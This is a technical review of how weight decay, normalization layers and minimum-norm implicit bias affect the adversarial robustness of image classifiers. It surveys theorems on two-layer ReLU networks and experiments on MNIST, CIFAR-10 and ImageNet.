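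Zhang and colleagues measured input derivatives in networks without batch normalization. With stochastic gradient descent, weight decay reduced the squared Frobenius norm of the input-output Jacobian from 564 to 142 in a VGG16 and from 2,765 to 1,074 in a ResNet32, so the norm itself fell by factors of about 2.0 and 1.6. With K-FAC, an optimizer that uses estimates of the loss's curvature, the norm fell by factors of about 3.1 and 5.7. They proved that weight decay under K-FAC amounts to penalizing this Jacobian norm in a linear network with standardized, uncorrelated inputs. Weight decay can therefore make an unnormalized network less sensitive to its input, though its margins need not grow. Zhang and colleagues point out that this mechanism does not carry over to batch-normalized layers, where shrinking the weights leaves the Jacobian unchanged. Their third mechanism is specific to optimizers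 like K-FAC, where small weights keep a stabilizing constant from overwhelming the curvature estimates.

### Weight decay in language models

The effective learning rate also explains most of weight decay's effect on the training loss of language models. For Adam-type optimizers, this rate is $\eta/\|w\|$ instead of $\eta/\|w\|^2$, because they already divide out the size of the gradient. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 without decay, using a learning-rate schedule that reproduced the effective learning rate of runs with decay. In 32-bit precision, the loss curves matched throughout training. In the 16-bit format common for large models, the runs without decay diverged, so decay also helped keep training stable.

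Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the test more precisely on a 124-million-parameter Llama model. After they matched the effective learning rate, the losses with and without weight decay differed by 0.0048 on average, less than the 0.011 to 0.016 difference from changing only the random seed.

They also found a case in which larger weights were better. Under the same learning-rate schedule, a run whose weight norm grew faster late in training reached a lower final loss than the run with ordinary weight decay. The faster growth lowered the effective learning rate at a stage when smaller steps helped.

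Larger runs show the same pattern. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that in a 1.2-billion-parameter AdamW run, the norms of attention weights rose as the learning rate warmed up and fell as it decayed. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) finds that the effective learning rate falls over time without weight decay, and that the time AdamW runs take to reach equilibrium depends on the learning rate. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) treats weight decay as a second learning-rate setting.

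### Where the norm still affects the function

The final layer of a classifier normally has no normalization after it, so decay there acts as it does in a linear model trained on the earlier layers' features. Zhang and colleagues varied decay on the final layer separately and saw little effect on test accuracy. Nearly all the benefit came from decaying the convolutional layers, even though batch normalization made the scale of their weights irrelevant.

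Rescaling a single gain $\gamma$ changes the network's function, because the gains set the relative strength of different features. However, van Laarhoven noted that in a ReLU network, the next normalization layer cancels a common change of scale, so weight decay effectively regularizes only the gains of the last normalization layer. This holds for a plain stack of layers, but in a residual network the gains can also determine how much a block contributes relative to the input it is added to. Many practitioners exempt gains and biases from decay anyway.

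Transformers depart further from scale invariance. A typical block normalizes its input, computes an output, and adds that unnormalized output to the original input. Doubling the block's last weight matrix doubles the output but doesn't change the input it is added to. Weight decay can therefore directly change the function the network computes, although Kosson and colleagues found that the weights of an ordinary GPT-2 often rotated at close to the rate expected for scale-invariant weights.

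Liu and colleagues fixed the model's normalization gains to make it more nearly scale-invariant. The effective learning rate then predicted the loss less accurately, with the average mismatch growing from 0.0052 to 0.0184. The prediction should have improved if scale invariance were the reason it works. They left the cause open and limited their claims to the loss, since two models with the same loss curve can have different internal representations. Such models could also differ in robustness.

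### Does batch normalization make networks more vulnerable?

Normalization may also make networks more vulnerable to attack, besides disabling the norm penalty. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained networks with and without batch normalization and attacked both with PGD. The table gives some of their results under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs, and the ImageNet figures count a prediction as correct if the true class is among the top five.

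| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy without / with batch norm | Accuracy under attack without / with batch norm |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 98.0% / 97.9% | 66.7% / 22.9% |
| SVHN, VGG8 | 92.6% / 94.5% | 27.1% / 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 87.9% / 88.7% | 52.9% / 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 91.7% / 93.0% | 40.3% / 28.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.6% / 95.9% | 20.3% / 14.9% |
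| ImageNet, VGG16 | 90.4% / 91.5% | 32.8% / 22.0% |

Batch normalization lowered accuracy under attack in every row, while clean accuracy rose slightly in all but the first. The gap is smallest for the WideResNet, but its "without" version kept one normalization layer just before the classifier.

None of these networks is robust by the usual standard. The budget was 0.03 for CIFAR-10, but Galloway and colleagues had standardized the images, so pixel values ranged from about −2 to 2. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, the budget is about 2/255, a quarter of the 8/255 used on the RobustBench leaderboard. A network with 52.9% accuracy at the smaller budget could still have near-zero accuracy at 8/255.

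The attacks used 20 steps on most datasets, and the paper states that they were not a formal security evaluation. If these attacks were weak and failed more often on the unnormalized networks, those networks would have looked more robust than they were. Two checks make this less likely to explain the whole gap. Doubling the number of steps on a batch-normalized VGG16 changed its accuracy by only 0.4 points. On ImageNet, adversarial examples also transferred less well from normalized to unnormalized networks than the other way, and transferred attacks do not need the target's gradients.

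The learning rate could also confound the comparison, because the same nominal value produces different effective rates with and without normalization. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison, the normalized VGG8 started from a learning rate ten times higher and trained for just as long. Its accuracy under attack was still only 40.6%, compared with 55.6% without normalization. This rules out a lower learning rate as the explanation, but not every other difference in training.

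Galloway and colleagues suggest that batch normalization discards information about the distances between inputs. They also cite a theoretical result that stacking these layers makes gradients grow exponentially with depth. The division by a small $\sigma$ in the earlier example may also contribute to adversarial vulnerability, since it amplifies changes in directions where natural data vary little but an attacker can move the input.

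### Decay in place of normalization

In the same paper, Galloway and colleagues argue that weight decay can remove a supposed link between vulnerability and the number of input pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had predicted that vulnerability grows with the square root of that number. Galloway and colleagues enlarged MNIST images from 28 pixels across to 56, 84 and 112, then trained a linear classifier on each version.

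Without decay, accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 0.1 fell from 53.9% at the original image size to about 18% at 56 pixels and 5% at 84. With decay, accuracy under attack at every larger size stayed between 96% and 100% of that 53.9%, and clean accuracy barely changed. But the decay coefficient also increased with image size, from 0.01 to 0.0225 to 0.05, and training on the original images used no decay.

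The linear theory explains why such an adjustment works. Enlarging an image $k$ times in each direction replaces every pixel with $k^2$ copies. Dividing each weight of the small-image classifier equally among the copies preserves its scores and its $\ell_1$ norm, and hence the damage from an $\ell_\infty$ attack. But the sum of squared weights falls by a factor of $k^2$, so the coefficient must rise by $k^2$ to keep the training problem the same. Going from 56 to 84 pixels requires a factor of $9/4$, which is exactly the ratio of 0.0225 to 0.01. The experiment shows that more pixels need not mean more vulnerability, but using the same decay coefficient at both sizes would not have produced this result.

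They then applied the same coefficients to a ReLU network with two hidden layers, with batch normalization on one hidden layer or on neither. The figures show accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.1.

| Image width | Batch norm | Without decay | With decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | no | 53.2% | 87.9% |
| 56 | yes | 8.6% | 66.2% |
| 84 | no | 47.6% | 87.9% |
| 84 | yes | 6.1% | 65.1% |

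Weight decay helped a lot here, and without normalization it removed the decline between the two sizes. It also helped the normalized network, where most layers had no normalization and so were still subject to the ordinary effects of a norm penalty. Clean accuracy fell more with normalization, to 93.3% at the larger size, compared with 97.0% without it. These are small networks on handwritten digits, so this success is little evidence about how weight decay affects deep classifiers of photographs.

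### What a sweep over λ varies

Suppose an experimenter trains a batch-normalized network at $\eta=0.1$ with $\lambda$ ranging from 0.0001 to 0.01, then measures robust accuracy. As $\lambda$ increases across this range, the equilibrium norms of the scale-invariant weights fall by a factor of 3.2, which by itself does not change any margin. The angle these weights rotate at each step rises from 0.0045 to 0.045 radian, the same increase that a hundredfold higher learning rate would produce at a fixed $\lambda$. A change in robustness may well be real, but the effective learning rate is the most direct candidate for its cause.

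Varying the learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$ while holding their product constant is a better test, though not a perfect one. Kosson and colleagues did this with a ResNet-20 and still saw test accuracy change, because the learning rate also controls how fast the biases and gains move, and because the weights take different paths to equilibrium. Fixing the length of the weight vectors during training avoids the second problem. Controlling for the final layer also requires keeping its weight decay constant and using an attack loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.

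## Is the network with the smallest weights the robust one?

Loose bounds, rescaling symmetries and normalization layers all let weight decay shrink the weights without enlarging any input-space margin. Suppose none of these applied, and training always found the smallest weights that fit the data. In a linear model, those weights would give the largest possible $\ell_2$ margin, but in a two-layer ReLU network they can give a margin many times smaller than that of another network that fits the same data.

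### The minimum-norm problem

For two classes with labels $y_i=\pm1$ and a single score $f_\theta(x)$, the ideal outcome of a norm penalty is the solution of

$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every training example } i.$$

Here $\theta$ contains all the weights and biases. Without the constraint, the smallest weights would simply be zero.

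The same problem can be written as maximizing a margin. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying all weights and biases by $c$ multiplies the score by $c^2$. The parameter-space margin divides out this effect:

$$\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\min_i\,y_i f_\theta(x_i)}{\|\theta\|_2^2}.$$

If we rescale $\theta$ until its smallest lead is 1, its squared norm is $1/\gamma(\theta)$, so the smallest weights are those with the largest parameter-space margin. In a linear model without a bias, dividing the smallest lead by $\|w\|_2$ gives the smallest input-space margin. In a deeper network, the parameter-space margin measures how much lead weights of a given size produce, and its definition doesn't involve moving the input.

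### How training leads to this problem

Weight decay approaches the minimum-norm problem as its coefficient $\lambda$ goes to zero. If the network can fit the data, the loss at the penalized minimum also goes to zero, and with the logistic loss this requires the weights to grow without limit. At large norms, the example with the smallest lead dominates the loss. Suppose two directions for $\theta$ have parameter-space margins of 0.10 and 0.11, and there are 1,000 training examples. At a squared norm of 1,000, the better direction has an average loss of at most $e^{-110}$. The other has at least one example with a lead of only 100, so its average loss is at least about $e^{-100}/1000$, or 22 times larger. This ratio keeps growing with the norm, so in the limit the minimum can only lie along the direction with the largest parameter-space margin.

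Long training without any penalty has a similar effect. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) relies on a theorem due to Lyu and Li and to Ji and Telgarsky. The theorem covers homogeneous ReLU networks, whose score is multiplied by a fixed power of $c$ when every parameter is multiplied by $c$. The networks are trained on the logistic or exponential loss with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, it falls to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to that of a KKT point of the minimum-norm problem.

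KKT stands for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, who formulated the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum. In this problem the conditions are

$$\theta=\sum_i\alpha_i\,y_i\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i),\qquad \alpha_i\ge0,$$

with $\alpha_i=0$ for every example whose lead exceeds 1. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and the examples with a lead of exactly 1 hold them in place. The true minimum satisfies these conditions, but so can points that are not even local minima. A theorem about all KKT points therefore covers both the ideal solution and whatever solution gradient flow actually finds.

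Ordinary weight decay gives an equation of the same form at any strength. Where the gradient of the penalized logistic loss is zero, $\theta$ is again a weighted sum of the terms $y_i\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)$, with

$$\alpha_i=\frac{1}{2\lambda n\,\big(1+e^{\,y_i f_\theta(x_i)}\big)} .$$

Every example now has a positive coefficient, but those with the smallest leads have the largest ones.

### Three networks that fit the same data

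Vardi and colleagues study nearly orthogonal inputs of length $\sqrt d$. The effect is easiest to calculate when the inputs are exactly orthogonal. Suppose $d=10{,}000$ and there are 3,332 training inputs of length 100, half in each class. Any two inputs are about 141 apart, which is far enough for a robust classifier to exist.

One such classifier, which Vardi and colleagues construct explicitly, has one hidden neuron per example:

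$$f(x)=\sum_j y_j\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{2\,x_j\cdot x}{d}-1\Big).$$

At the training input $x_i$, neuron $i$ receives an input of 1 and every other neuron receives −1, so only neuron $i$ is active and the score is $y_i$. Each neuron's weight vector has length $2/\sqrt d=0.02$, so a perturbation shorter than 50 cannot switch neuron $i$ off or any other neuron on. For inputs that are only roughly orthogonal, with inner products of at most $cd$ in absolute value for some $c<1$, their theorem guarantees that a similar network withstands perturbations of length up to $\frac{1-c}{4}\sqrt d$, which is about 25 when $c$ is close to zero.

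The negative biases make this network's parameter norm larger than it needs to be to fit the training data. Removing them and halving the input weights gives a network in which neuron $j$ computes $\max(0,\,x_j\cdot x/d)$, and every training example still gets a score of exactly 1 or −1. But each training input now lies at the threshold of all the other neurons. A small step towards all the inputs of the opposite class switches on 1,666 neurons at once, and their effects on the score add up.

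The weights can be smaller still if the network uses a single neuron for a whole class. That neuron's weight vector is then the sum of the class's inputs divided by $d$. The table compares the three networks after rescaling each neuron to minimize the penalty.

| Network | Sum of squared weights and biases | Shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation that brings the score to zero |
|---|---|---|
| one neuron per example, with biases of −1 | 6,665 | 50 |
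| one neuron per example, no biases | 66.6 | 2.45 |
| one neuron per class, no biases | 1.63 | 1.73 |

Networks with smaller weights are less robust. Sharing a neuron among $k$ examples reduces the penalty because the sum of $k$ orthogonal vectors of equal length is only $\sqrt k$ times as long as one of them. Without biases, the rescaled penalty is twice the path norm. A neuron shared by $k$ examples adds $\sqrt{k/d}$ to the path norm, while $k$ separate neurons add $k/\sqrt d$. However, the shared neuron is sensitive to movement along all $k$ inputs at once, so its gradient at each example is $\sqrt k$ times as long as that of a separate neuron without a bias.

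Among networks without biases, the function in the last row has the smallest possible penalty. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a neuron with input weights $u_j$ and positive output weight $v_j$ can add at most $v_j\|u_j\|_2\sqrt{kd}$ to the total score of the $k$ positive examples. That total must be at least $k$, so the products $v_j\|u_j\|_2$ must sum to at least $\sqrt{k/d}$, and the shared neuron reaches this minimum. The same holds for the negative class.

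Near the training inputs, the network with the smallest weights makes the same decisions as the linear classifier with the largest margin, and both have a margin of 1.73. The ReLU network could have had a margin of 50, but only by using its nonlinearity, with large biases keeping most neurons inactive near each input. The penalty discourages such biases.

### Every KKT point has the same weakness

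Vardi and colleagues proved that the problem is not limited to one convenient example. Let $p$ be the largest absolute inner product between two different training inputs, and suppose that each class makes up at least a fraction $c$ of the $m$ examples. If

$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)},$$

then for every two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point there is one vector

$$z=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad \|z\|_2=O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2m}}\right),$$

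that changes the decision on every training example. Subtracting $z$ from a positive example lowers its score to −1 or less, and adding it to a negative example raises the score to at least 1.

The KKT conditions express each neuron's input weights as a combination of training inputs:

$$w_j=v_j\sum_i\alpha_i\,y_i\,s_{ij}\,x_i ,$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is active at $x_i$, 0 if it is inactive, and something between the two exactly at the threshold. A neuron with a positive output weight therefore contains positive multiples of positive examples and negative multiples of negative ones. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, its dot product with $\sum_i y_ix_i$ cannot be negative. For a neuron with a negative output weight, the dot product cannot be positive.

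Moving a positive example in the direction of $-\sum_i y_ix_i$ never increases the input to any neuron with a positive output weight, so these neurons cannot raise the score. The neurons with negative output weights might all be inactive at first, and then a small increase in their inputs would have no effect. But the KKT conditions limit how far below the threshold their inputs can be, so a short initial move brings them all up to it. Any further increase in their inputs lowers the score. The combined effect cannot be too weak, because these same neurons must produce a margin of 1 on every negative example.

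For exactly orthogonal inputs with $d=10{,}000$, $m$ near $d/3$ and balanced classes, the quantities in the proof give a perturbation of length 8.7 that defeats the KKT network. About 0.6 of this length brings the neurons to their thresholds, and the other 8.1 changes the score by 2. The theorem guarantees that the robust network withstands perturbations up to length 25. If $d$ rises to one million with $m$ still near $d/3$, the guarantee rises to 250, while the perturbation that defeats the KKT network stays at 8.7. The rounded constant at the end of the published proof gives 88 instead of 8.7, which is more than 25, so with that constant the comparison shows a gap only when the dimension is larger. The true figure is probably often lower than either, as suggested by the bias-free example, whose score reaches zero after a perturbation of length 1.73.

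The vector $z$ depends on the training data but not on the network's width, its initialization or the particular KKT point. The same perturbation therefore works on many images and many networks. Researchers have observed both effects in practice and call them universal adversarial perturbations and transferability.

### How much data the theorem allows

The limit on $m$ is severe unless the inputs are almost exactly orthogonal. Random inputs of length 100 in 10,000 dimensions typically have inner products of around 100 in absolute value, and the largest inner product grows with the number of inputs. The condition then allows only about a dozen examples. With so few, the proof's constants give a perturbation longer than the inputs, so for random data the theorem is informative only in much higher dimensions.

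Experiments suggest that the effect itself is not so restricted. Vardi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on random inputs with random labels, using between $d^{0.5}$ and $d^{1.5}$ examples for dimensions $d$ from 100 to 1,000. In every case, at least 92% of the training examples had a lead close to the smallest one. A perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ along $\sum_i y_i x_i$, summed over those examples, always changed the decision on all of them. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

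These runs continued until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, with a learning rate that kept increasing so that the tiny gradients still had an effect. Ordinary training stops much earlier. The theorem covers only two-layer networks and $\ell_2$ perturbations of training examples. One extension allows arbitrarily large datasets, provided that the examples with a lead of exactly 1 satisfy the original conditions, but it is hard to predict when they will.

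### Clustered data

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes the restriction to training examples. The data come from $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal, and all points in a cluster share the same label. The number of clusters now plays the role that the number of examples played before, so the training set can be much larger than the dimension, as long as it contains enough examples to represent every cluster.

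Frei and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every KKT point classifies new examples accurately. They also proved that if each class has a constant fraction of the clusters, a single perturbation of length on the order of $\sqrt{d/k}$ changes such a network's decision on almost all new examples. Another two-layer network, with one neuron per cluster and a bias of −2 on each, is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of length up to $\sqrt d/8$.

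A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example. If the clusters are tight, with a radius of about 1, it also classifies new examples correctly, but changing its decision takes a perturbation on the order of $\sqrt d$. A classifier for these data therefore need not be fragile. The network is fragile because, near any one input, it stays sensitive to the directions of all $k$ clusters, much as a linear classifier does, although it needs to respond to only one.

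This theorem also needs a very high dimension. At $d=10{,}000$, its conditions allow at most 26 clusters when the centres are exactly orthogonal and each cluster has a radius of about 1. The conditions allow no clusters if the radius is about 100, which is also the norm of each centre.

### Changing the activation or the labels

Whether the smallest weights are robust depends on what the network can compute cheaply. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU with an activation that penalizes poor alignment between a neuron's weights $u$ and its input $x$:

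$$\frac{\max(0,\,u\cdot x)^p}{\|u\|_2^{\,p-1}} .$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary ReLU. For inputs of length 1, a larger $p$ multiplies the ReLU's output by the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $x$, raised to the power $p-1$.

The exponent $p$ on the cosine determines whether sharing one neuron among several inputs takes smaller weights than using a separate neuron for each. Suppose $k$ orthogonal inputs of length 1 each need a score of 1. A single neuron that points along their average has a cosine of $1/\sqrt k$ with each of them, so the product of its output weight and input-weight length has to be $k^{p/2}$. For $k$ separate neurons, the products add up to $k$. With 100 inputs, the total for separate neurons is 100, while the shared neuron needs a product of 10 if $p=1$ and 1,000 if $p=3$.

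Other ways of sharing do no better when $p=3$. The squared cosines between one direction and a set of orthogonal inputs add up to at most 1, so the cubed cosines do too, and the cubes add up to 1 only if the neuron points straight at a single input. The minimum-norm network therefore has separate neurons for separate inputs, and with this activation and this kind of data, it is also the robust one. Min and Vidal showed that the corresponding classifier withstands perturbations of almost $\sqrt2/2$ of the input's length, whereas the classifier built from class averages fails at about $1/\sqrt K$ of it, where $K$ is the total number of clusters in both classes. For the 3,332 orthogonal inputs of length 100, these distances are about 71 and 1.73.

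They proved these margins for classifiers constructed by hand. They conjectured that gradient flow reaches these classifiers from a small random initialization, and supported this with a partial analysis of the early phase of training. In simulations with 1,000 dimensions and ten clusters, the neurons of an ordinary ReLU network aligned with the two class averages, while those of a network with $p=3$ aligned with the ten separate clusters. The $p=3$ network was much more robust.

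The advantage carried over to some real data. When Min and Vidal trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, robust accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack rose with $p$, and clean accuracy rose slightly too. The neurons did not learn the individual digits, though, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement. Results were similar for photographs from the Caltech256 dataset, which they grouped into ten artificial classes and passed through a pretrained network before classification. In both experiments, they trained only a shallow network.

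In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved the part of the conjecture about ordinary ReLU networks, for clusters with exactly orthogonal centres. They analysed gradient descent over a finite number of steps instead of starting from the KKT conditions. With a small initialization and fixed output weights, the input weights of each hidden neuron approach a nearly uniform average of the cluster centres. The network is then vulnerable to perturbations on the order of $\sqrt{d/k}$. Convergence to a KKT point can be logarithmically slow, so the fragility might have appeared only after impractically long training. The finite-step result makes that less likely.

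Li and colleagues also found a remedy that does not change the activation function. If the training labels identify each example's cluster and not just its class, a two-layer ReLU network learns the clusters separately, and the binary classifier derived from it has a margin on the order of $\sqrt d$, the best possible for such data. A neuron that averages several clusters responds equally to all of them, so it does not help distinguish them. Li and colleagues report that more detailed labels also improved robustness in experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, even with standard training.

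### Directions that the data do not use

Weight decay does protect against one kind of perturbation in these models. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies training data that lie in a subspace of the input space, leaving $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions unused. Without weight decay, training only adds multiples of the training inputs to a first-layer weight vector or subtracts them, so the part of the vector that points outside the subspace keeps its random initial value. The trained network therefore remains sensitive to directions in which the training data don't vary.

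Melamed and colleagues measured this sensitivity by the part of the input gradient that is orthogonal to the data. For a network with $m$ hidden neurons, of which $k$ are active at the input, its length is with high probability between

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{md}} .$$

If the data occupy 32 of 784 dimensions and half the neurons are active, these limits are 0.49 and 0.98. They also proved that a single direction orthogonal to the data can change the decision on any input in the subspace, but this result requires many more unused dimensions than neurons. At $d=10{,}000$, it requires several thousand unused dimensions even for a network with ten hidden neurons.

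An L2 penalty removes this sensitivity step by step. The loss has no gradient in the unused directions, so weight decay acts there unopposed and multiplies that part of the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, if the penalty is written as $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$. After $T$ steps, the upper limit on the orthogonal gradient is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T\sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{md}} .$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, the factor $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ is 0.61 after 10,000 steps and 0.007 after 100,000. Judging by the gradient, an orthogonal perturbation would have to be roughly as long as the input to change the decision when the factor is 0.007, for $d=10{,}000$, inputs of length $\sqrt d$ and scores of ordinary size.

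The proof assumes that only the first layer is trained, but Melamed and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they trained every layer on seven points along a line in the plane. The decision boundary ran close to the line without a penalty, and adding one moved it much further away in the orthogonal direction.

In the minimum-norm solution, the part of each first-layer weight vector outside the data's subspace is exactly zero, because at a KKT point every such vector is a combination of training inputs. Training without a penalty also approaches this state, but only because the other weights slowly outgrow the part outside the subspace, which stays frozen. Weight decay approaches it much faster. Normalization layers should not cancel this benefit, because the gradient maintains the part within the subspace while the rest decays, which changes the weight vector's direction as well as its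 length.

Real images only approximately fit the assumption. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance, and in MNIST 153 of 784 do. The remaining directions still carry some variation, so the loss has a gradient there that can counteract the decay.

The protection also covers only perturbations that leave the data's subspace. Melamed and colleagues projected MNIST onto 32 dimensions, trained three-layer networks on it and varied the initial size of the first-layer weights. In their theory, smaller initial weights have the same effect as an L2 penalty in directions orthogonal to the data. They made the networks more robust to orthogonal attacks and to unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace. The perturbation that defeats every KKT point, $\sum_i y_ix_i$, is a sum of training inputs multiplied by their labels, so it lies within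 that subspace.

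## What happens in experiments when weight decay is turned up?

Heavier weight decay makes linear classifiers and some small networks for handwritten digits harder to fool. But in the broadest sweep on photographs, the heaviest decay made all four classifiers less robust, even though it improved their ordinary accuracy. At the usual perturbation budget, those classifiers had almost no robust accuracy at any strength of decay.

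### Linear classifiers on MNIST

In the experiments that introduced adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues varied weight decay only for linear classifiers. They trained three of these on MNIST and searched for the smallest perturbations that would reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. The table also includes two networks, each with two hidden layers of sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

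| Model | Decay coefficient | Training error | Test error | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| linear | 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| linear | 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| two hidden layers of 100 | 0.00001 or less | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| two hidden layers of 200 | 0.00001 or less | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |

They chose the coefficient of 1 to see whether adversarial examples would still exist under an extreme penalty, and found that they did. The classifier needed perturbations 2.3 times as large as under the lightest decay, but its test error was nearly three times as high. The middle setting gave a better tradeoff, requiring 61% more distortion than the lightest decay while adding two percentage points of test error. Multiplying by 28, the square root of the number of pixels, converts these distortions to $\ell_2$ lengths of roughly 1.7, 2.8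 and 3.9, from lightest to heaviest decay.

The perturbations also transferred unevenly between the classifiers. Those made for the lightly decayed classifier raised the heavily decayed one's error to 22.7%, barely above its ordinary training error. Those made for the heavily decayed classifier raised the error of the other two classifiers to 71.9% and 76.2%. Part of this asymmetry arises because the heavily decayed classifier required larger perturbations. But it also fits the linear theory, in which strong decay turns the weights towards the difference between the class means. A perturbation in that direction makes a digit look more like the average digit of another class, which should affect any reasonable classifier.

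Fooling the two networks with hidden layers took about as much distortion as fooling the lightly decayed linear classifier, although the networks' test error was less than a quarter of the classifier's. Each network was trained with only one decay setting, so these results cannot show how a network with hidden layers responds to a heavier penalty.

### An L1 penalty that stopped training

Goodfellow and colleagues penalized the absolute values of the first-layer weights in a maxout network while training it on MNIST. Each hidden unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. With a penalty coefficient of 0.0025, the training error stayed above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but had no regularization benefit.

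Adversarial training worked well on the same task with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25. It reduced the error under a one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the adversarially trained network was also larger. In a linear model, the perturbation budget and the L1 coefficient both multiply $\|w\|_1$, so they can be compared directly. Here the budget was a hundred times larger than the L1 coefficient that stopped the network from fitting.

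Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation was that an L1 penalty overestimates an attack's damage when there are several classes, and overestimates it even more when there are many hidden units. For example, a first layer of 240 units, the size used in the original maxout network for MNIST, has at least 188,160 weights. If their average magnitude were 0.01, a coefficient of 0.0025 would produce a penalty of about 4.7, which is twice the cross-entropy loss of guessing among the ten digits at random.

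This experiment is weak evidence on whether the penalty improves robustness, because Goodfellow and colleagues did not report accuracy under attack for a penalized network. Galloway and colleagues objected that it was a single data point from a network of unreported depth, and found it unclear whether the penalty had been combined with adversarial training.

### Favourable results on small digit networks

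Tanay and Griffin repeated the test with ordinary weight decay and got a more encouraging result. They trained LeNet, an early, small convolutional network, on MNIST with decay coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.1. The heavier decay reduced test error on clean images from 1.6% to 1.2%. It also made the convolutional filters smoother and left some of them almost uniform.

To compare robustness, Tanay and Griffin first adjusted each network's softmax temperature so that both had the same median confidence on the test set. They then took one image of each digit and followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen wrong digit a probability of 0.95. The heavily decayed network needed perturbations with a larger $\ell_2$ norm, and these were easier for people to interpret. Because the networks' median confidence had been matched, smaller logits alone cannot explain this difference.

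Ten images are too few to estimate robust accuracy, however, and the lighter setting was close to no decay. Training for 50 epochs at a batch size of 300 takes about 10,000 steps. With the learning rate of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9, a coefficient of 0.0001 would shrink a weight that received no other gradient by only about 0.5% over the run, while a coefficient of 0.1 would shrink it by more than 99%. The experiment therefore compares substantial weight decay with practically none, so it is a fair test of whether decay can help but not of how the benefit grows with its strength. Tanay and Griffin reported that decay seemed to help less as models became more nonlinear.

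Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, instead measured certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the correct prediction. They proved this with interval bound propagation, which calculates, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each unit's value under every allowed perturbation. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and used a budget of $\ell_2$ length 1.

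| Decay coefficient | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Estimated Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 58.3% | 102.6 |
| 0.0001 | 96.4% | 59.4% | 100.9 |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 67.5% | 87.0 |
| 0.01 | 94.0% | 84.1% | 40.1 |

The heaviest weight decay raised certified accuracy by almost 26 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and clean accuracy is an upper bound, so robust accuracy lies between 58.3% and 96.5% without decay and between 84.1% and 94.0% with the heaviest decay. Because these ranges overlap, decay may have made the network easier to certify without making it more robust.

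Interval bounds are calculated as if the units of a layer varied independently, although they all depend on the same input, so effects that would cancel in the actual network add up in the calculation. Weights that rely less on cancellation therefore give tighter bounds, even if the decision boundary stays where it was. The estimated Lipschitz constant fell by a factor of 2.6, which suggests that the function also became smoother, but the correct class's lead over the other classes may have fallen too. Abuduweili and Liu left the study of that lead's effect for future work.

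In their comparison of architectures, a four-layer network with 128 units per layer gave results close to those obtained here without decay. A two-layer network of the same width reached 94.2% clean accuracy and 86.4% certified accuracy, so the heaviest decay gave the four-layer network about the same accuracy on both measures as removing two layers. Starting the four-layer network from smaller weights was less effective than decay, giving 92.8% clean and 72.0% certified accuracy, both lower than with a decay coefficient of 0.01.

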